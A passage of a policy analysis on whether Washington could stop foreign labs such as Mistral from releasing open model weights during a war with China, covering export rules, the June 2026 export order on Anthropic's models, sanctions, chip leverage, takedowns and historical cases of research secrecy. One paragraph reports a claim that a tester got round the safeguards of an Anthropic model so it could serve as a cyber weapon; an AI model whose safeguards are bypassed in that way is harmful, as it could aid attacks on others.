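Reviving the 2025 rule would not stop open releases. To catch a model such as Large 4, BIS would have to:

1. put weights back on the control list, along with the foreign direct product rule for models trained abroad;
2. remove the exclusion for published weights, both from the list entry and from the general rules;
3. lower the compute threshold or replace it with a test of capability, such as skill at hacking;
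4. drop the exemption for models weaker than the best open one, because while Chinese labs publish better models, that exemption would protect most European ones.

BIS could restrict publication without removing the exception for allies, because that exception never allowed transfers to China and anyone in China can download a public file. The law firm Wiley notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS has long treated making software available for download abroad as an export.

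The US could change its export rules quickly because BIS can issue them without first inviting public comment. BIS released the text of its November 2026 rule three days before the rule took effect. The EU's 2025 update to its dual-use list took effect about ten weeks after the Commission adopted it. In a short blockade of Taiwan, US law could change before the fighting ended while EU law stayed the same.

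American courts might object to export controls on model weights on free-speech grounds. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway. A French lab would have a weaker case than an American one, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. An American who wanted to download the French lab's model could still claim a right to receive it.

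US export rules on models made abroad would be harder to enforce than to draft, because BIS cannot send officers into a Paris office to delete a file. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

### The June 2026 order

The US government has used export law to restrict AI models, though so far only American ones. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for named exports. Anthropic then needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, even its own foreign employees in the United States.

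Anthropic had no reliable way to sort users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls this the first time a government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a partner trusted by both the government and Anthropic had found a way round Fable's safeguards that made the model usable as a cyber weapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had found only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

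Commerce gave two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

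On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, certain trusted partners and those partners' foreign employees from the controls on Mythos 5. The partners included American organisations that run critical infrastructure. The controls on Fable 5 remained. On the same day, another AI developer said it was giving its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request and without any letter. Commerce ended the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, eighteen days after they began.

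Lawyers raised several objections to the original order:

- Remote access may not be an export. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software on someone else's server did not count unless the user received the code or other controlled technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many of its members thought BIS lacked the power.
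- The model may not be controlled "technology". The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Commerce did not name that item.
- The military-intelligence rule applies to particular countries. Commerce used it to restrict every foreigner, including citizens of allied countries.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the government might answer the first objection. Commerce could argue that giving customers access to a model amounts to handing it over, because they can copy much of its ability by training another model on its answers. The essay finds this argument weak because BIS does not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as a release of its source code, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct that code from the program.

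Rozenshtein thought the government had a plausible case overall, and he considered weights the clearest fit for export law because they are the technology itself. This is a risk for labs that publish their weights. If Commerce could bring a foreign model under the EAR and remove the publication exclusion, it would not have to argue about remote access, because publishing the weights hands over the whole model.

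Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, a week before the controls ended. An order that lasts a few weeks can have most of its effect before a court decides whether it is lawful.

The episode is much weaker evidence of what Washington could do to Mistral. Anthropic is an American company with its models in the United States, so Commerce did not need the foreign direct product rule. Anthropic also had a service it could switch off, whereas nobody could have recalled the models if it had published the weights.

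BIS can also tell a foreign company, by letter or by telephone, that a foreign-made item is subject to the EAR, though it must confirm a telephone notice in writing within two working days. But the notice has to be based on a foreign direct product rule, and after the November repeal BIS would have trouble finding one that covered an open release. A letter would still have some influence on Mistral, because the company buys American chips and would not want to challenge BIS in court.

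### Sanctions and informational materials

The president could also impose sanctions. After declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat, he can use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to restrict dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest. Sanctions can apply to services as well as goods, and those against Russia already cover some cloud services.

But in 1988 Congress passed the Berman Amendment, which bars the president from using this power to restrict trade in "informational materials", such as publications, films and recordings. The same limit applies to the president's powers under the Trading with the Enemy Act, an older law for use in wartime. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on the Berman Amendment when they blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok.

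Research papers are plainly informational materials, and Legion LegalTech argued that Fable and its answers are too. A judge might agree that weights qualify because they are information in digital form, or might see them as a working tool. The exemption for informational materials also excludes material that the government controls under certain national-security export laws, so putting weights back on the BIS list might remove any protection they had.

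The exemption protects a lab's publications better than it protects the lab. The Treasury could freeze a foreign company's American assets and forbid Americans to do business with it, while still letting them download what it had published. Such sanctions could ruin a company with American investors and suppliers. Being a citizen of an allied country does not prevent them. In August 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court.

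### The Siberian pipeline dispute

Allied governments have sometimes ordered their companies to disobey American export law. The best-known case began after Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981. President Ronald Reagan blamed the Soviet Union and barred American companies from supplying equipment for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to western Europe. European companies with large contracts for the pipeline kept working on it, some using turbine designs licensed from the American company General Electric.

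On 18 June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that made equipment under American licences. It applied even to contracts they had already signed. Washington was claiming authority over goods made in Europe because they used American technology, as it did with model weights in the 2025 rule.

Britain's prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, was one of Reagan's closest allies, but she told Parliament that it was wrong for one powerful country to stop existing contracts. On 2 August her trade secretary used the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 to forbid four companies from complying with the American ban. One of them was John Brown Engineering, which was building turbines in Scotland for the pipeline.

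France went further and, on 23 August, requisitioned the services of Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texas company, and ordered it to deliver its compressors. Three left Le Havre by ship on 26 August. Washington immediately barred Dresser France from receiving American goods and technology, and the parent company cut off its access to a technical database in Pittsburgh. The United States imposed similar penalties on John Brown and on Italian and West German companies.

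In September a Dutch court ordered another American-owned subsidiary to deliver equipment bound for the Soviet Union, finding that the United States had no jurisdiction over the sale. Reagan lifted the ban on 13 November, less than five months after extending it. He announced that the allies had agreed to work on a common policy for trade with the Soviet bloc, but France denied having agreed to this. The pipeline was carrying gas to western Europe by early 1984.

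The 1982 dispute is good evidence that allies can defeat an American order when they act together and care enough about the outcome. They had jobs and energy supplies at stake, and they resented that Washington was still selling grain to the Soviet Union. A European government might feel much the same if Washington told Mistral to stop publishing while American companies kept releasing open weights.

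A war with China would differ from the 1982 dispute, when the United States was not fighting the Soviet Union and nobody expected the pipeline equipment to help sink a ship. Thatcher would have found it much harder to defend John Brown's contract if the two superpowers had been at war.

### Blocking statutes

A blocking statute forbids companies from obeying certain foreign laws. The EU adopted one in 1996, after the United States threatened to penalise foreign companies for doing business with Cuba, Iran and Libya. It bars European companies from complying with the American laws listed in its annex, stops EU courts from enforcing judgments based on those laws, and lets companies sue to recover losses the laws cause them. Britain still has the blocking statute it used in 1982, and Canada has had a similar law since 1985.

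The EU statute would not immediately help a lab that wanted to publish, because its annex does not list the EAR. The European Commission can add a law to the annex, but the Council and the European Parliament normally have two months to object. When the United States restored its sanctions on Iran in 2018, the Commission adopted a new list on 6 June, which took effect on 7 August. Britain could act faster, since a minister can forbid compliance directly.

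The 2018 update did not keep European companies in Iran. The French oil company Total abandoned a large gas project there in August because it could not risk losing access to American banks and investors. Companies can also ask the Commission for permission to comply with a listed American law if disobeying it would cause them serious harm.

It is also hard to prove why a company stopped doing something. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case between an Iranian bank and Deutsche Telekom's German subsidiary, that a company may end a contract with a sanctioned customer without giving a reason. If the evidence suggests that the company was obeying American sanctions, however, it may have to prove in court that it was not. A lab that stopped publishing under US pressure would have no contract to break. It could say that its next model needed more testing, or that it had decided to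 sell access instead, and no customer could sue it for withholding the weights.

A company might lose less by clearly breaching the EU statute than by defying Washington. In Germany, the maximum fine for a breach is €500,000, a small sum for a company that needs thousands of American chips to train its next model.

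## Chips, hosting and access to US models as pressure

Washington could put pressure on a foreign lab even without a legal claim over its models. The lab probably trains on American chips and publishes through American websites, and its government may rely on American AI and intelligence. Some foreign labs belong to American companies. Premise 4 of the argument for closure holds if any one of these forms of pressure is strong enough.

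### Cutting off chips

Most third-country labs train on Nvidia chips. Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI models for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 of them. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that this will leave the project exposed to US jurisdiction. AMD, the best-known alternative supplier, is also American. Huawei makes AI chips too, but an allied lab could hardly buy them during a war with China.

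The US government could restrict chip sales to an ally within days. In November 2026 BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it feared buyers there would pass them on to China. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. BIS created this power to stop smuggling, but the commerce secretary could use it to add France and then license only buyers who agreed not to publish their models.

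An embargo would do little to stop the release of a finished model. Publishing weights takes a web server, and the chips a lab already owns would keep working. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch. Mistral could use the 4,000 chips that trained its Large 4 model to repeat a training run of that size every two months.

The lab would fall behind over time, though. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power used to train leading models grows four- to fivefold a year. If that continued, then after one year a lab with a fixed number of chips would have a quarter or less of the computing power it needed to keep pace, and after two years about a twentieth. Breakdowns would matter less. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days. Even if every fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would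 have lost only about 9% of its chips in a year at that rate.

A chip embargo would barely limit what Mistral could publish during a three-month blockade. The threat of an embargo might still deter Mistral from publishing, because it plans to expand its computing a hundredfold by 2030 and would have to weigh one release against years of chip supplies. An embargo would also reduce Nvidia's sales and hurt the French armed forces, which use Mistral's models.

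A war over Taiwan could weaken or strengthen the US threat to withhold chips. The chipmaker TSMC manufactures most of Nvidia's advanced chips in Taiwan, so a blockade would stop most deliveries to everyone, leaving Washington with few chips to withhold. But Washington would have a large say in who received chips from TSMC's factory in Arizona, and buyers would be desperate for them.

Brookings suggests that middle powers stockpile chips, make their software easy to move between suppliers, and invest in smaller models and more efficient training. A stockpile helps only if a lab buys it before the crisis, and chips lose much of their value within a few years.

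### Rented computing and the November 2026 rule

A lab that rents its chips is more vulnerable than one that owns them, because the provider can cut off its access immediately. Until recently, BIS did not treat renting out computing power as an export. The November 2026 rule narrows that position. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre in any country now needs a licence if they know the centre will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

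"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure based on a chip's speed and the precision of its arithmetic. About 760 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, or a few hundred newer ones, reach that total. Linked data centres count as one, according to Morrison Foerster.

French and Canadian labs can rent as much computing as before, because the rule depends on where the customer has its headquarters. Publishing weights does not provide anyone with computing power either, since a Chinese company that downloads Large 4 and runs it on its own machines uses no chips in Europe. The rule matters more to Mistral when it rents out computing, because it would have to check who ultimately owns its large customers.

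It could also serve as a model for a harsher rule. The licence requirement applies when a data centre changes how it uses its chips, even if the current owner took no part in the original sale. Centres that already served large Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS could write a similar rule against publishing models trained on advanced chips, and it could easily spot violations. The main penalty would be refusing the lab more chips, so the rule's effect would again depend on how much the lab wanted its next cluster.

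### The UAE chip agreement

The United Arab Emirates is the clearest case of Washington exchanging chips for concessions. In late 2023, before any formal agreement, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, G42, sold its stakes in several Chinese technology firms. It also removed Chinese equipment that a G42 representative valued at $1.7 billion to $2 billion, according to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*. The United States then reportedly approved Nvidia chips for a Microsoft-operated data centre in the UAE. CSIS doubted that the break with China was complete, partly because G42's Chinese investments had reportedly moved to another fund overseen by the same official, Sheikh Tahnoon.

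In May 2025 the United States and the UAE signed a framework that reportedly let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with up to 100,000 going directly to G42, 25 times as many as Mistral used for Large 4. In return, the UAE promised to invest as much in the United States as it spends on AI infrastructure in the region. The first delivery arrived in May 2026, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*.

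Access to chips also depended on security. After a meeting in March 2026, the State Department promised continued access "with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). It also acknowledged G42's progress on its Regulated Technology Environment, the company's system for protecting American technology.

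BIS eased its export licensing rules for the UAE on 10 July 2026. Its notice, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), cites the UAE's efforts to protect sensitive technology and its help during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. Chips for the UAE still need a licence unless the recipient and every end user are on an approved list. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) describes three approved groups, shown here with the bodies that the government's approval leaves out.

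| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips without a licence | Easier access to some military and dual-use goods |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | Yes, until 6 April 2027 | No |
| Listed American AI companies and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes |
| State-owned corporations, and contractors and grantees of government agencies | Only if BIS approves them separately | Only if BIS approves them separately |

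G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by the April deadline or apply again. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule does not define what this means.

The public conditions cover who receives the chips, how recipients protect them and where the UAE invests, but not what Emirati labs may publish. TII and MBZUAI both released open-weight models in January 2026, while the UAE was still waiting for its first delivery. The chips still arrived, so Washington apparently did not consider open models a reason to withhold them. But BIS does not publish individual licences, so a private condition on publishing is possible, and neither model was capable enough to be much of a concern to the Pentagon.

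The arrangement would make it easy to add such a condition in a war. BIS could demand it when G42 applied to renew its status. TII and MBZUAI may count as state-owned bodies or grantees, in which case they would need either their own approval or computing time from an approved organisation. An American official could argue that guarding the chips is pointless if anyone can download what they produce. If G42 became an American company, Commerce could send it an order directly, as it did with Anthropic. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to be the template for other Gulf states.

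Abu Dhabi would probably agree to stop releasing its Falcon models if the US made that a condition of access to chips. It has already thrown away working equipment to get American chips, and a few model releases are worth far less to it than a five-gigawatt data-centre complex.

### Taking down weights and papers

Labs in third countries mostly put their weights on Hugging Face, their code on GitHub and their papers on arXiv, a free archive where researchers post work before peer review. Hugging Face is an American company with French founders, Microsoft owns GitHub, and Cornell University ran arXiv for most of its history. US officials could contact all three in an afternoon and ask them to restrict what they host. The legal protections for published material would matter only if one of them refused, and in the first week of a war all three might comply.

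In August 2022, GitHub removed the code for Tornado Cash, software that hides where cryptocurrency payments come from, on the same day the US Treasury sanctioned it. People could still find the software elsewhere, and Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, soon posted a copy in protest. In September the Treasury confirmed that Americans could publish the code, and GitHub restored it.

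Removing a model from Hugging Face would hurt ordinary users outside China most, because many programs download models from the site automatically. It would have less effect in China, where Hugging Face has been largely inaccessible since 2023 and developers use mirrors and ModelScope, a similar site run by Alibaba.

A lab that wanted to keep publishing would have several ways to do it:

- It could rent European servers. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up a terabyte, which a user with a fast office connection of one gigabit per second can download in a little over two hours.
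- It could use BitTorrent, a system in which users download pieces of a file from one another, so there is no central copy to remove. Mistral released its first model this way in September 2023. The lab would only need to post a short link and a digital fingerprint that lets users check the file is genuine.
- It could upload the model to ModelScope. This would be easy technically but disastrous politically, because in a war with China it would look like delivering the model to the enemy.

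Papers are even easier to move, since most are only a few megabytes. French researchers can use HAL, the national archive, and anyone can use Zenodo, run by CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. Researchers who left arXiv would lose some readers, because most AI researchers look there first.

In early 2023, someone leaked the LLaMA weights through BitTorrent about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people went on using and modifying the model. A takedown order would therefore delay a determined lab by a few days at most, though it might stop a hesitant one, such as a university whose lawyers saw the order as a warning.

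### Withholding American models and intelligence

The US government can cut off access to American models faster than it can cut off chips. In June 2026, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to cut off access, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI limited access to its new models under pressure from the administration, according to RANE's *From laissez faire to licensing* (2026). In a war, Washington could reserve the best models for countries whose labs had stopped publishing.

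Losing access to US models would put more pressure on governments than on labs. Mistral can use its own models or Chinese ones, but ministries, banks and hospitals would lose tools they depend on. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that British researchers, companies and hospitals had been using the most advanced model when "a foreign government" switched it off, as Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts wrote to the US government that the export-control order had taken the best models away from defenders. During a war, a similar order could leave ports and power grids that American forces rely on less well defended.

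The June order also strengthened the case for European AI. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency in 2027, described it as a wake-up call and said that a country dependent on others' technology "can be unplugged overnight". Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* argued that the order had intensified ambitions for sovereign AI around the world. A second cut-off would probably win Mistral more public money, but the French government could spend it on models whose weights are not published.

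Washington's power to bargain with access also depends on a framework it has not published. The administration reportedly finished this "voluntary framework" for developers of the most capable models in early August 2026, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. As of October, it was still unclear whether the framework prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

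Whether US developers need government permission to share their models matters a great deal to allies. If they don't, Britain's AISI can arrange to test a new model directly with the company, and the US government would need a separate order to stop it. If they do, the government could withhold access without announcing anything, and could offer access as a reward for secrecy.

Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework also does not cover open models, so American companies can release open weights without going through it. Washington would have to change that before it could credibly ask Mistral to stop releasing open weights.

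Withholding intelligence may put more pressure on other countries than withholding AI models, though its record is mixed. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine, and it resumed about a week later when Ukraine accepted an American ceasefire proposal. In 1985 New Zealand turned away an American warship because it might have carried nuclear weapons. The United States cut back the intelligence it shared, but New Zealand responded by writing its ban on such weapons into law.

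France falls somewhere between Ukraine, which was fighting for survival, and New Zealand, which faced no serious threat. It has its own spy satellites and nuclear weapons, but it also wants American help against Russia. A French president would be unlikely to give up that help to protect the release of one model. Washington, in turn, would be taking a large risk with European security if it withdrew that help to suppress the release.

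### Labs that American companies own

Google bought the London lab DeepMind in 2014 and decides what the lab's employees may publish. The US government could therefore restrict DeepMind's publications by persuading or ordering Google, without asking the British government.

Google DeepMind already holds back some research for commercial reasons. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the lab was delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months and making researchers convince several colleagues before publishing. In May 2024 DeepMind published its protein-structure model AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* without the code. Six months later it released the code and offered the weights to academics on request.

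The lab still publishes many papers, and Google releases the weights of its smaller Gemma models but not those of its leading Gemini models. It is unclear whether the six-month delay still applied in late 2026. If it did, a wartime request would extend an existing practice, and few outsiders could tell when the reason for a delay had changed from profit to security.

Under the Protection of Trading Interests Act, the British government could forbid Google's British subsidiary to obey an American order, but it could not make the company publish research it preferred to withhold, and might not want to.

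An American order could still disrupt Google if it barred foreigners from the company's best models, as the June order did at Anthropic. It would lock out most of the London staff, and the Commerce Department would probably have to exempt them quickly. Some researchers might leave for a European lab that still published, as Arthur Mensch left to found Mistral, but they could not take confidential work with them. *Business Insider* reported in 2025 that some DeepMind staff in Britain had to wait up to a year before joining a competitor.

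American investors have much less control over Mistral. Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in the company, but neither owns enough to dictate what it publishes. ASML, a Dutch company that the American chip industry cannot do without, became Mistral's largest shareholder in September 2025.

### What allies could withhold in return

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the high-bandwidth memory in AI processors. Japanese companies supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals used with ASML's machines and more than half of the world's silicon wafers. If these three countries acted together, they could seriously damage American chip production.

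A halt in memory shipments could disrupt production of new AI processors within weeks, unless the American company Micron could fill the gap. Refusing to sell new lithography machines would take much longer to have an effect, because chipmakers would keep using the ones they had, though without ASML's engineers and spare parts.

Washington could also retaliate. ASML depends on American factories, because it makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego. South Korea and Japan rely on American forces for their defence and are within range of Chinese missiles. Slowing the production of chips for American weapons during a war with China would endanger both countries.

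Japan's own experience with export controls is discouraging. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, it tightened controls on three chip materials that South Korean companies needed. The companies kept producing and looked for other suppliers, and Japan lifted the controls in 2023 without having won the dispute.

The EU has had a formal procedure for retaliating against economic pressure since December 2023, and the measures it allows include export restrictions. But the Commission may take four months to examine a case, and member states then vote on whether the pressure amounts to coercion, so a short blockade would be over before the EU could retaliate.

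Brookings advises middle powers not to use these supplies as a threat, because that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. It argues that mutual dependence still gives all sides a reason for restraint. American officials would have to consider that dependence before cutting off chips to the whole of Europe, but it would protect a single lab much less. For example, the Dutch government would have to risk ASML's business so that a French company could publish weights.

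## Fission research in 1939–40 and encryption in the 1990s

In two earlier cases, people in the United States tried to limit the spread of knowledge that researchers elsewhere could publish. In 1939 physicists in New York asked foreign colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. Both cases resemble AI publication more than the 1982 pipeline dispute does, because they concerned information that anyone could copy.

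### Szilard's appeal

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that neutrons can split uranium. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany and was living in New York, saw that a bomb might be possible if each split released more than one new neutron, because those neutrons could split more uranium in a chain reaction.

Szilard wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to keep any such result secret. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" and put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%, according to Szilard's memoir in *The Intellectual Migration*.

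On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the main French group in Paris, to warn that a chain reaction might lead to very dangerous bombs. He proposed nothing definite but promised to cable if the Americans agreed on a plan. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot about uranium, without mentioning secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so Joliot's group published a paper in the 18 March issue of *Nature* showing that uranium releases neutrons when it splits.

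The Columbia physicists had independently found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another refugee, Edward Teller, then persuaded Fermi to ask the journal to delay printing them. When the French paper appeared, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published how many neutrons each split released, and a chain reaction depends on that number.

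On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Joliot's colleague Hans Halban and to the British physicist Patrick Blackett. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to prove who had made a discovery first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would meanwhile exchange manuscripts privately. Blackett and John Cockcroft, another leading British physicist, agreed to support the plan. A rival group in Washington promised to hold back its papers. Niels Bohr doubted that secrecy would work but drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to cooperate.

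### Why the French refused

Around 5 April the French cabled that the plan was very reasonable but came too late. They had learned of a February report by an American news service that the Washington group had seen neutrons coming from uranium. Szilard answered that these were stray neutrons released seconds after the split, too few to sustain a chain reaction. Joliot replied that he favored publishing now.

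Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, pieced together the French group's reasons from private papers and interviews:

- Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy.
- If another group published first, the French might lose the credit, and with it the money to develop nuclear power. They expected power stations long before bombs.
- They doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement. As far as they knew, it came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia, and neither Fermi nor Bohr had written to support it.
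- They thought German and Soviet scientists already understood the importance of chain reactions and would probably see any manuscripts that circulated privately.
- A second news release, in March, wrongly described the French discovery as confirming one that the Washington group had already announced.

Joliot was less opposed to secrecy than his cable suggests. In a letter to Szilard later in April, he agreed with the principle of a pact but argued that it would work only if it covered every laboratory able to do the research. A Paris AI company could argue today that a pact to withhold research would work only if it included Chinese labs such as Moonshot and Z.ai.

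The official American history of the bomb, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, attributes the refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review* sent before all the Americans had joined the agreement. A better-organised appeal might therefore have had a chance. It would have needed Fermi's or Bohr's signature and would have had to reach Paris before the February news story.

### Who read the French papers

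On 7 April the French group sent *Nature* an estimate that each fission released three or four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5. The Columbia group had estimated about two, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. *Nature* published the French estimate on 22 April, and it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction could work.

In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government and began experiments with uranium. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. The paper thus helped start official research in both countries, and Weart thinks it may have done so in the Soviet Union too. Secrecy might have delayed both the British and the Germans, although the Germans would still have known about fission, since they had discovered it.

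George Pegram, who headed Columbia's physics department, decided that secrecy was hopeless and let his group publish its papers. He did so partly because a colleague mistakenly believed that the results had leaked. The colleague had found that a physicist in Illinois knew them, but Szilard had told that physicist in confidence.

French openness ended when war broke out in September 1939, and scientists in France, Britain and Germany all stopped publishing on fission and anything else of military interest. Lew Kowarski, a member of Joliot's group, dated its last open publication to about that month, in an interview quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. One of the group's papers appeared in a French journal's October issue. Szilard read a reprint early in 1940 and concluded that a reactor made of uranium and graphite, a form of carbon, would probably work.

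By then Joliot was working for the French state. Physics Today's *France's Oppenheimer* (2025) recounts that he wrote a confidential memo urging the armaments minister to obtain Norway's stock of heavy water, a rare material useful in reactors. The stock reached Paris in March 1940. Within a year of refusing Szilard, Joliot had accepted secrecy because France was at war and its government wanted the work.

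### How American physicists came to censor themselves

The United States was still neutral, and its physicists went on publishing into 1940. Szilard began by withholding one of his own papers, a detailed calculation for a graphite reactor. He also suggested that the government pay young physicists extra to make up for papers they could not publish. Officials would not impose secrecy, and in April 1940 an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

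That spring Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made graphite practical for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, but he agreed after Pegram made the same request. In late May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new element that could itself be split. The element was plutonium, which was later used in the Nagasaki bomb. Szilard persuaded Turner to delay publication.

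On 15 June 1940 the *Physical Review* published a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who had made element 93, neptunium. Neptunium is the first step toward plutonium, though neither man had seen the connection. Scientists in Britain and elsewhere protested. Britain, which was at war, was asking researchers in the neutral United States to keep quiet, as Washington might ask Europeans to do in a war over Taiwan. But silence at Berkeley might not have kept the discovery secret for long, because a letter from Tokyo dated 3 May (Nishina, Yasaki and colleagues, 1940) had already inferred the existence of another isotope of element 93.

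Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had meanwhile proposed a committee to screen papers before publication. The National Research Council set it up that spring to cover every field of military interest, with Breit in charge of uranium. It worked as follows:

1. A journal editor who was unsure about a paper sent Breit a copy.
2. Breit usually circulated it to his subcommittee, whose members included Pegram and Szilard's friend Eugene Wigner.
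3. Breit told the editor whether to print the paper.

Authors could still expect credit, because Breit planned to eventually publish the withheld papers with their original dates. Work on element 94, later named plutonium, reached the *Physical Review* in January 1941 but appeared only after the war (APS News, 2024).

The scheme was voluntary, and Smyth reports that it was very successful. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed it six months earlier, before German troops overran France. American physicists adopted secrecy about eighteen months before the United States entered the war.

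### Whether one refusal defeats voluntary secrecy

The events of April 1939 suggest that it does. Once Joliot had refused, Pegram gave up and both groups published. But nobody tried Szilard's alternative, that the Americans stay silent anyway. Szilard expected Joliot to change his mind because "we would know his results and he would not know our results".

The events of 1940 count against the claim. Joliot's papers were already public, but physicists could still keep later discoveries secret. These included Fermi's carbon measurement, Turner's prediction and a British calculation of how little of the rare uranium isotope U-235 a bomb would need. German physicists measured carbon's absorption wrongly, gave up on graphite and never obtained enough heavy water. The Americans were lucky that the Germans made this error, but as Weart points out, Fermi's figure could have led them to a different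 approach if it had been published.

By refusing, Joliot could reveal only what his group knew in 1939. His refusal did not oblige anyone to publish later discoveries, and by 1940 the French had stopped publishing too. Unlike Szilard's attempt, the second American one had the backing of the National Research Council and did not depend on a foreign laboratory's consent. The German advance through France had also won over doubters such as Lawrence.

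If Mistral refused to stop publishing at the start of a war, it would similarly give away the models it had then. That would make American secrecy pointless for the rest of a long war only if Mistral, or someone else still publishing, kept up with the American labs.

### American controls on encryption

An encryption program is harder to break if its key is longer, because each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. DES, a common American standard, had a 56-bit key, which allows 2<sup>56</sup> (about 72 quadrillion) possible keys. A 128-bit key allows 2<sup>72</sup> times as many.

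In the 1990s Americans could use encryption of any strength at home, but companies generally needed a licence to export strong products. The government also used the export rules to influence the domestic market, because most companies did not want to pay for two versions of a product, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*. Officials wanted companies to adopt key recovery, in which a third party keeps a spare key that the police can obtain.

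U.S. export controls on encryption covered programs posted online as well as boxed products. *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations* (Hecker, 1999) notes that two lower courts had treated software as constitutionally protected speech, but the Clinton administration rejected that view and kept the controls in force.

### What programmers elsewhere published

Foreign programmers did not have to wait for the Americans to change their rules:

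- In Australia, Eric Young and Tim Hudson wrote SSLeay, a free implementation of the system that protects web traffic.
- In Canada, the OpenBSD project in Calgary released an operating system with strong encryption built in.
- In Norway, Ståle Schumacher led volunteers who scanned thousands of printed pages containing the code of PGP, an American program for encrypting email. The US rules did not cover printed books, so the pages could leave the country legally. The volunteers then published an international version online.
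- In Germany, Werner Koch wrote GnuPG, a free replacement for PGP, and in 1999 the economics ministry helped pay for its development.

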